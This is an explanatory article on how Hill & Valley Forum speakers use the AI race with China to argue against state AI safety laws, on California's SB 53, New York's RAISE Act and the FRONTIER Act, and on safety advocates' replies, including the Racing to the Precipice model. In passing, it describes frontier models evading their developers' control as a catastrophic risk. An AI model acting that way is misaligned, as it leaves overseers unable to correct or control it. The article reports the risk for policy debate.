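# The Hill &amp; Valley Forum's race-with-China argument and the debate over AI safety regulation

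## What is the Hill & Valley Forum, and how do its speakers describe the race with China?

The Hill & Valley Forum is an annual gathering in Washington, D.C., where technology founders and investors meet members of Congress and senior officials. Jacob Helberg, a former Google policy adviser, founded it with two venture investors, Christian Garrett of 137 Ventures and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund. It began as a private dinner about China and technology. By March 2026 it had become a full day of 25 sessions dominated by artificial intelligence.

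Many of the Forum's speakers hold the race framing, the view that Washington should judge AI policy chiefly by whether it helps the United States stay ahead of China. This view conflicts with the aims of AI safety advocates, who want rules against severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. They are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some who hold the race framing reply that such rules could cause the country to lose its lead. They favor preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, or a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not make or enforce AI laws. The framing also shapes two disputes among the Forum's speakers, one over export controls (federal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad) and the other over open-weight models (models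 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

### From a private dinner to a public stage

In 2021 Helberg published *The Wires of War*, a book about an escalating technological clash between Western democracies and authoritarian countries such as China and Russia. The following year he gathered about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers for a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row, according to a Washington Post article that ran in the Daily Herald as *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*. The dinner was meant to introduce lawmakers to the still rare Silicon Valley companies that wanted to sell defense technology to the federal government. Many of these start-ups, including the weapons maker Anduril, had grown with money from billionaire investor Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund.

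Sources disagree on the date of the first dinner, but the evidence favors autumn 2022. NBC Chicago's *Venture Investors, U.S. Lawmakers Join Forces to Fight Tiktok & Chinese Influence* (2023) presented the Forum as a new working group in March 2023, when the wider press noticed it, and some later accounts treat that month's dinner as the first. But two days before that dinner, The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Forum's first event "last fall" had impressed Representative Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China. The founders also call the 2025 event the "fourth annual" one on the feed of *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast*, by Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett (2023), which would put the first in 2022.

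The forum drew attention because of TikTok. Its March dinner fell on the eve of a House hearing at which the app's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, was to testify. Helberg, 137 Ventures and Founders Fund paid for the dinner, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill Build an Anti-China Alliance* (2023). Helberg argued that Chinese law compels companies and citizens to comply with intelligence requests and to keep their compliance secret, so an app with a Chinese owner could never be safe. He called TikTok China's "most potent espionage operation" against the United States; a TikTok spokesperson told CNBC there was "no truth" in this. For more than a year, Helberg accepted every speaking engagement and flew to Washington three times a week. In April 2024, President Biden signed a law to force the app's sale or ban it.

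The Post's reporters credited the group with helping to draft and promote that law, and described Helberg's warnings as "largely undocumented." Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told them that the country had moved to ban a platform "on the speculation of self-interested tech millionaires," who now wanted public money for their AI products and no interference. Helberg, by then an adviser to the data-analysis and defense contractor Palantir, called such criticism "unhealthy." He said that companies profited from making weapons in the Second World War and that the whole country benefited even more. He conceded the financial interest but argued that it didn't matter. Whether it matters depends on whether the danger is as large as he believes, and the TikTok campaign never publicly established that it is.

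Within weeks of that victory, the Forum held its first public event, on May 1, 2024, in an auditorium in the Capitol complex. AI was the main subject. Senators of both parties took part, including Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, and Donald Trump sent a video message. The next year's event had the theme of rebuilding industrial power. Helberg opened it by boasting that "we've made the 2021 counter-culture the 2025 mainstream culture," according to *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* (Newcomer, 2025). By the March 2026 event he had joined the State Department, and he has said he did not help organize the event. About 1,500 people came, according to *Welcome to the war party* (Dwoskin, 2026).

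In a press release, the Hill & Valley Forum (2026) called itself "a bipartisan, bicoastal alliance of technology accelerationists," meaning people who advocate faster technological development. On its website, *Why We're Here* instead traces the Forum's origin to the need for "a neutral, credible forum" and gives its mission as bringing government, industry and capital together, because technological leadership will decide the century's "defining geopolitical competition." The mission statement does not mention China, and neither text takes a position on AI regulation. The Forum's claim to be bipartisan is disputed. Dwoskin pointed out that all three founders support Trump; Marcy Simon, the Forum's head of communications, replied that Democrats such as Senator Maria Cantwell had spoken in 2026 and that the dialogue would continue under any administration.

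The Hill & Valley Forum provides the venue and the general theme, while its founders and, much more often, their guests make the specific claims about China.

### What speakers mean by the race

The guests use the word "race" for at least four contests: for military advantage, for economic dominance, over whose values AI will carry, and for national survival. They often talk about several of these without distinguishing them. Claims about each contest need different evidence, and a country could easily be ahead in one and behind in another.

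The speakers' argument is most concrete when it concerns the military. One panel at the 2024 event was titled "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor." The announced speakers were the CIA's chief technology officer, a senior policy official from the Department of Homeland Security and Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona. In an interview before the event with The Washington Times (2024), Helberg said that the country was in "a technology Cold War with China" and had to develop military AI as fast as it could. Responsible Statecraft reported that at the event Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, argued that Americans would have to accept AI drones that make "life and death decisions," since their enemies would surely build them. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that because America's adversaries were moving fast, "we have to act really quickly."

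Two years later Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, said that Chinese military documents were already discussing AI weapons in the early 2010s, while Americans were still arguing over whether technology companies should work with the Pentagon at all. He concluded that the United States was "playing catch-up." His claim was about weapons and procurement, but it also bears on rules for commercial chatbots. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China* reports that the US military was using Palantir's Maven, a system that classifies targets and recommends weapons for strikes, with Anthropic's commercial model Claude embedded in it. A rule that slowed the development of frontier models could therefore affect the military too, though the military argument alone doesn't establish how much a rule would slow them.

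Vinod Khosla, the investor who co-founded Sun Microsystems, has made the economic case most fully. In a 2024 Forum session with Young, moderated by Helberg, he said that victory in the AI race "means economic power," and that this power brings influence over social policy and ideology, as Konrad (2024) reported for Forbes in *Inside The Silicon Valley Influence Battle For AI's Future*. Upstream, which published a recording as *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024), summarized the stakes as economic and military control over Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Khosla repeated his argument on a Fortune podcast in March 2026, saying that whoever wins the AI race will win the race for economic power and influence worldwide, according to Gordon (2026) in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*.

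Keith Rabois, a managing director at Khosla's firm and Helberg's husband, said much the same at the 2026 forum. He said the firm does not invest in China because whoever does best with AI "will dominate the economic future of the globe." Emil Michael, a former Uber executive turned Pentagon official, had made the point more sharply in 2025, after the venture firm Benchmark reportedly decided to back Manus, a Chinese AI start-up. He said there was no shortage of high-quality American AI companies to invest in. Benchmark's Bill Gurley, one of the few prominent investors with a different view of China, was not there to reply.

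None of these speakers explained why the economic prize should go to a single winner, and one of them gave a reason to doubt it. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, conceded in 2026 that China has one marginal advantage, that it is "a little bit more practical" and treats AI as something to use for economic gain. If the gains come from using AI across an economy, having the best model some months earlier may matter less than the word "race" implies.

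Speakers make two different arguments about values. Joshua Kushner, founder of the investment firm Thrive Capital, said in 2025 that the most capable AI "needs to be built with American democratic values," and that the consequences for the Western world would otherwise be "quite extraordinary." He is concerned with the values built into the systems themselves. Khosla argues that the winner's values will spread because it will grow rich and gain influence over other countries' politics, whatever its models were trained to say. Widespread use of models that are American in origin or character would address Kushner's concern but not Khosla's, which depends on who gets the money. Senator Jim Banks, another Indiana Republican, made a separate moral argument in 2026 about how the contestants behave. He called the race "a moral fight" because China "is going to lie, steal, and cheat."

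The Forum's speakers have given the least support for their largest claim, that national survival is at stake. In a 2026 session on AI and institutions, described in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026), Senator Rick Scott of Florida said, "The government of China wants to destroy our way of life." He added that he believed the same of Iran and Russia. Scott was describing China's intentions, and he moved on to the need to "outcompete" China without explaining what a lead in AI would enable Beijing to do. Rabois likewise spoke of "an existential AI race," but the reason he gave was economic dominance, which a country can lose and still survive, as Britain did. AI safety advocates, by contrast, use "existential risk" to mean the possible destruction of humanity by a technology that nobody controls. The shared word makes it easy to hear the two arguments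 as competing warnings about the same danger.

Each version of the race favors different policies. A race for military advantage favors faster procurement, a race for economic dominance favors adoption and investment, and a contest over values favors supplying American models to other countries. Putting the race ahead of nearly everything else would be justified only if survival were truly at stake.

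Speakers have used the race to argue for a wide range of causes, so the framing is not in itself an argument for deregulation. In 2025 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum used it to argue for more electricity production. Others used it to argue for skilled immigration while the Trump administration was revoking foreign students' legal status. Confino (2025), in *Inside Washington's tech summit, Silicon Valley's elite gently make the case*, quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, as saying that the country would "win this game" if it could keep the brightest minds. Khosla named too little immigration among the biggest risks to the American lead. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, used the argument against the administration, saying its threats to immigrants and cuts to university research would reduce the country's capacity to innovate.

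### Where the speakers disagree

The sharpest dispute at the 2026 event was over chips. Nvidia, whose processors train most of the leading models, had recently won approval from both governments to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been a headliner at the Forum in 2025. In 2026, Munis wrote, Nvidia was the conference's "unnamed culprit," as lawmakers including House Speaker Mike Johnson pressed executives to keep American technology from rivals. Smuggling added to the unease. The week before the event, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the hardware maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

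Banks had sponsored a bipartisan bill on the subject, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. As the bill stood in March 2026, a company that wanted to export advanced AI chips would first have to certify that it had given American customers the opportunity to buy them. It would also need a license to export them to "countries of concern." When chips were scarce, American customers would therefore get the first chance to order. The bill would put a new legal duty on one of the most valuable companies in the United States, and Banks defended it by invoking the race with China.

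Sankar, who shared the stage with Banks, agreed with such defensive measures but said the country must also "play offense." He called AI "an American birthright" and said the Chinese had obtained it only through "distillation attacks." Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one to reproduce its abilities. If Sankar is right, chip controls leave a large gap, because distillation requires access to a model's answers but not ownership of the hardware that produced them. Sankar overstates the role of distillation, though. Gordon noted that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI often design for efficiency and get strong results from limited hardware, which requires engineering of their own.

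The case for selling chips to China rests on a prediction that withholding them will speed up China's own chip industry. After the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in late 2022, Chinese companies responded by investing in domestic manufacturing, and Huawei now makes processors that partly replace Nvidia's best. Marc Andreessen, an investor who was not involved in the Forum, according to the Post, argued in 2024 that the United States should use its "full power" to spread American AI, including by exporting it to China. Supporters of export controls reply that partial substitutes still leave China behind. Both camps accept the race framing but disagree on a question of fact, namely whether withholding chips slows Chinese developers more than it speeds up China's chip industry.

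Open-weight models have produced a similar split. At the 2024 event, Khosla called for locking down leading American models. Two months earlier, he had argued the point with Andreessen online, asking whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla considered AI the greater danger because "a bomb affects one area" and AI would affect all areas at once. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and an ally of Khosla's on this issue, gave a more specific reason. He said a freely available model might help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer could not take it back after releasing it.

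Andreessen said he assumed that Chinese agents were already downloading updates from the leading American companies every night, in which case closing the models would hinder only honest users. Khosla disagreed, telling Konrad that restricting access might not prevent a Chinese breakthrough but would keep rivals trying to catch up. Who is right depends on how well AI companies can guard their own systems. If security is as poor as Andreessen assumed, withholding the weights achieves little until it improves.

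Both sides had money at stake. Khosla had put $50 million into OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, while Andreessen's firm had led an investment of more than $400 million in Mistral, a French developer of open ones. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, called the demand for closed models and regulation "classic regulatory capture," meaning that leading companies were using rules to keep competitors out. Khosla and Hoffman did want rules, but only "pretty light" ones like Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. So in 2024, one of the Forum's most emphatic speakers on China also supported some AI regulation.

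At the 2025 event, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said, "I don't want the best open weights model to be a Chinese model." By then, Chinese companies had released open models that came close to the leading American ones. Companies in the United States have since started using Chinese open models; Airbnb's customer-service chatbot, for example, runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

Khosla feared that China would copy American models, though he expected plenty of open tools to remain available. Weil feared that the world would build on Chinese models. An American company could in principle address both fears by keeping its strongest model closed and releasing a weaker one that still beats every Chinese rival. This becomes difficult when the best Chinese open model gets close to the American frontier, because the company would have to release something near its best work to beat it, which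 is what Khosla wanted to prevent.

In a 2026 speech entitled "Broken Bureaucracies vs. The Tyranny of Technologists: Who Will Save The West?", Stephens rejected both overregulation and a "blank check" for Silicon Valley. He said that if government and industry could not work together, China would decide the country's future. His models were Franklin Roosevelt, who enlisted Ford to build more than 18,000 bombers, and the Pentagon research agency that developed the forerunner of the internet. In both cases the government set the goal and private firms or researchers did the work. He spoke during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Claude, and he criticized companies that try to dictate terms. He said that declining government work is legitimate but not morally neutral, and that a government that "accedes to the demands of tech" would permanently change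 the country's character. He also criticized Washington for inaction, saying that "the government isn't legislating much of anything at all" these days.

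## How did the race become an argument against safety rules and state AI laws?

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, has spoken at all three of the Forum's public events. He criticized overregulation each time, targeting Europe in 2024, Washington in 2025 and the states in 2026.

In 2024 Johnson said that regulating AI companies too heavily would stifle innovation and competition. He gave the example of Europe, objecting in remarks quoted by Axios that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was sending delegations to help the European Union apply its rules to American companies. Some countries wanted to copy the EU's approach to AI, and Johnson called for international cooperation to keep American companies competitive against China.

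A year later, China had become Johnson's main reason for restraint in regulating AI. Most of his 2025 speech concerned energy, taxes and government spending (Office of Speaker Johnson, 2025). On AI, he said that overregulation could drive the American industry "out of existence" and give up ground to China in "a race that we cannot afford to lose." He thought Washington was prone to overregulating, and he did not mention state laws. Three weeks later, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reported that Johnson considered the provision vital for national security. Greene, a Georgia Republican, called it a "violation of state rights" and pledged to vote against the bill if the provision stayed in.

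By March 2026 Johnson was talking about the states directly. In remarks published by the Office of Speaker Johnson (2026), he said Congress's first task was to deliver "a single national framework" and avoid "a patchwork of state regulations." He argued that constant shifts in policy confuse the market and that companies need to know tomorrow's rules will be consistent with today's. He said the framework would protect children, safeguard communities and support creators, and that Congress would use "existing structures" to set safeguards. He summarized his approach as "regulate only where we must," which leaves room for some rules, but he named none aimed at the severe harms that worry AI safety advocates.

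Johnson also asked companies to keep their technology, investment and jobs in the United States, even if that meant accepting "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries." He called "minor friction from high standards" part of operating in a principled country. He was not talking about safety rules, but he was willing to put American companies at a small disadvantage for a national purpose, and a supporter of mandatory safety testing could make much the same argument.

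Johnson did not discuss catastrophic risk, whether from misuse or loss of human control, in his 2025 or 2026 speech, and Axios's short account of the 2024 speech doesn't mention it either. He did acknowledge public unease. In 2025 he responded to it by pointing to the benefits of cars, aircraft and the internet, and in 2026 he said that "complacency and fear have always been America's only limitations."

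### The July 2025 summit

On July 23, 2025, the day the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, the Forum and the *All-In* podcast hosted a summit in Washington called "Winning the AI Race." David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, was also Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and had helped produce the plan. Goldman (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* that the Forum's three founders joined Sacks on stage. Sacks told the audience that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable."

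Trump thanked the Forum and asked Helberg to stand up, then called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future." According to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he argued that under 50 sets of laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules," so one hostile governor could put a company out of business. He admitted that people had warned him this position was unpopular. Trump also said that AI brought "peril as well as progress." AI safety advocates see that peril as the reason for safety rules, but Trump took AI's power as a further reason for America to develop it "first and best."

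Vice President JD Vance gave his best-known line when asked how much American policy should depend on China's position. According to the unedited transcript in Speak's *Winning the AI Race*, he said that if Americans were "regulating ourselves to death" and letting the Chinese catch up, they should blame their own leaders. He then qualified this, saying that too much attention to China could become "a little bit of a crutch." Vance granted that AI raised problems of consumer protection and data privacy, but he thought governments that were terrified of such problems would get the worst of them and none of AI's benefits.

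The Action Plan was milder about state laws than Trump's speech. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money and withhold AI-related funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations. It also recommended that Washington not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation," as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* called the funding conditions "a soft moratorium." A state could keep its law but might lose funds, and the plan left officials to decide which laws were burdensome.

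Spokane Public Radio's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) reports that Anthropic shared the concern about a patchwork of state laws but still opposed proposals to stop states from protecting their citizens against powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act."

Co-hosting the summit did not commit the Forum to Trump's view of state laws, and the Forum takes no position on them in its mission statement or 2026 press release. Helberg, a Forum founder, separately opposed a federal policy. Axios noted that in 2024 the Washington Post reported he was working to dismantle Biden's executive order on AI and write a replacement for a possible Trump administration.

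### The argument in steps

Johnson, Trump and Vance each made parts of an argument that can be set out like this:

1. Leadership in AI decides national power.
2. America's lead over China is narrow, so even a modest delay could lose it.
3. Safety rules, and differences between state rules, slow American developers enough to matter.
4. Chinese developers bear no comparable burden.
5. Therefore rules on AI should be few, and they should be federal.

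Khosla and other Forum guests defended the claim about national power at the greatest length. The speakers at the summit disagreed about how narrow America's lead is. Vance cautioned against complacency, and Johnson later warned that America's chance to lead would not last indefinitely. But Trump said the United States was leading China "very, very substantially." These statements are compatible if a large lead can disappear quickly. If it can't, a modest delay is unlikely to decide the race.

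Trump touched on the comparison with China's rules when he discussed copyright. He said American companies could not pay for every book and article their models learned from, because "China's not doing it." That claim about copyright payments doesn't establish that Chinese developers are free of rules on safety or anything else.

The conclusion calls for rules that are both uniform and few, and these two demands need different support. The cost of complying with many different laws is a reason for a uniform rule, which could be strict or lenient. The case for few rules has to rest on the cost of the rules themselves. Trump's own account of the problem was mostly about strictness. If the most restrictive state sets the rule for everyone, developers in practice face one demanding standard rather than 50 conflicting ones.

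The argument also depends on a premise its advocates rarely state: that slower development would do more damage than the rules would prevent. Someone could accept the other four premises and still support a rule that greatly reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Johnson doesn't make this comparison in his speeches. He describes the drawbacks of regulation but leaves out the worst harms it might prevent.

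### What the state laws require

Four measures have drawn much of the attention. Three concern severe harm from frontier models, and the fourth, Colorado's, concerns discrimination by automated systems.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, a threshold meant to cover only the largest projects. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make it possible to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that federal rather than state policies should protect America's lead in AI.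 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting instead that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company tests for and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.

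SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

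When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

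A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a modest framework and keeping to it, so most of the direct burden is documentation and reporting. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require a developer to get a model approved before release, build a shutdown mechanism or hire an auditor. It also bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, which limits the patchwork within California, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

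New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar pattern. The legislature's first version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

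Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, applied to systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess the systems' effects, tell people when AI played a part in a decision, and offer an appeal if the decision was unfavorable. The law could apply to a small employer using software it bought, while SB 53 applies only to the few companies that train the largest models. An estimate of what Colorado's law would cost businesses is therefore little evidence of whether SB 53 slows frontier development.

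### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Senators revised the House's ten-year moratorium so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed it. Republican governors objected, as did advocates for states' rights and for children's online safety. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

That November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan's (2025) *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump supported them and demanded "one Federal Standard" in a post quoted in Fox News' *Trump aims to reshape global economy with historic new tariffs*. He argued that state overregulation threatened economic growth, complained of "Woke AI," and warned that China would easily catch up without a federal standard. House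 leaders considered adding the preemption language to the annual defense bill but left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot invalidate a state law by itself. It can direct federal lawyers to sue, but they must persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

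On March 20, 2026, four days before Johnson's third Forum speech, the White House published recommendations for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard." The same day, Johnson and four other House Republican leaders promised to act on the recommendations. They said in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026) that Congress had to do so to "beat China in the global AI race." EPIC called the White House proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

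The administration also pressured individual states. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May with a law based on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements." But other states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and the Illinois legislature had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315.

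In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined preemption of state laws with substantial federal rules. The draft would have required transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and checks by independent organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026) reported that Johnson had said the day before the release that the framework would "not over-regulate and stifle innovation" but would protect people from potential harms.

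The two sponsors introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as given in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), closely follows SB 53's, but the bill would impose stricter requirements on developers than the California law does. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would have to give a federally licensed organization continuing access to check whether their safeguards were adequate. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development or release after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violated such an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The bill would therefore provide the federal rules that had been demanded, but more of them than those demands called for.

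In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The moratorium would have blocked far more state regulation. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still criticized the preemption clause and objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

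On July 1 the FTC took another approach, asking for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law."

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and unless it passes before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption," which means federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave in place those "more protective" than the bill. That would largely reverse the purpose of the 2025 moratorium, because the strictest state could still set the rule for everyone, which is what Trump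 objected to at the summit. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

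## What do AI safety advocates answer, and does the argument hold?

AI safety advocates can agree that AI matters for national power and that China is a serious competitor without agreeing that there should be few rules. They mainly dispute the unstated premise that delay is worse than the harms the rules would prevent. They also dispute how much the rules slow developers down and how free Chinese developers are from regulation.

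### Harm that doesn't depend on who wins

If a frontier model helps someone make a pathogen, or escapes the control of the company running it, the harm to victims is the same whether or not the model is American. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, made a version of this point when introducing a recording of a 2024 Forum panel, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*. He worried that us-versus-them thinking would lead to bad decisions, and said the true "others" of the AI era were "not the Chinese, but the AIs themselves."

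Vinod Khosla, by contrast, told a Fortune conference in December 2023 that China was a higher risk than sentient AI by "orders of magnitude," according to *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead* (Beltran, 2023). He said AI "doomers," who expect AI to end in catastrophe, were worrying about the wrong thing. He thought sentient AI was about as likely to kill everyone as an asteroid was to destroy the planet. He also thought it 95% likely that Chinese bots would be influential in the 2024 election.

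If Khosla's asteroid comparison is right, rules against loss of control are hardly worth any delay. But he gave no argument for it, and a system does not need to be sentient to pursue a goal its operators never intended. The comparison also leaves out deliberate misuse, such as the bots he feared and the biological weapons that worried his ally Reid Hoffman.

At the 2026 Forum, Shyam Sankar criticized American labs' priorities, saying they were "obsessed" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He welcomed an aspirational goal, "like getting to Mars," but said that in places the pursuit "becomes a pathology." Munis reported that Sankar's example was doom-laden talk about jobs, so he wasn't answering fears about weapons or loss of control.

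Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, answered more directly on the 2024 panel. He accepted that AI carries risks but wanted governments to regulate its applications, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. He said regulating the underlying model was like asking makers of solar panels to guarantee that their electricity is safe in every appliance. Regulating applications works for harms that arise in a particular product, but not when someone asks a general-purpose model directly for help with a weapon, or when a model evades control inside the company that built it, before it has any customers.

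A better reply from supporters of the race framing is that American rules cannot stop a Chinese model from causing the same harm. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A California law would not have changed that. But K3 also performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models on these tasks, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). As long as the most dangerous capabilities appear first in American models, American rules apply to them from the start.

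### What racing does to precautions

Advocates also argue that the race itself makes a disaster more likely. The standard formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity, and when it equals 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

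Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at total safety, and neither knows how capable either team is. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. A win is worth 1, so this adds about 0.01 to the team's expected payoff. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive. As safety falls, a win becomes worth less, and at *s* = 0.5 the gain and loss from a further cut are equal, so neither team benefits from cutting more. At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25.

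The general formula for this case is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a single winner, in which every precaution slows a team down and no government enforces any rules. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally. Real developers release one AI system after another, and some safety work makes a product more useful to customers, which would weaken the pressure to cut corners.

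The same paper contains a good argument for staying ahead. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.25, and a lead of 0.5 gives 0.5. The follower could overtake only by taking much more risk than the leader, and past a certain point it would not consider the extra danger worthwhile. A larger lead therefore increases safety, but only because the leader uses it to take precautions. A country that gave up precautions to preserve its lead would get no safety from it. Talk of national survival doesn't help either, because treating a Chinese victory as equivalent to destruction means setting *e* at 1, and a higher *e* reduces the safety that a given lead provides.

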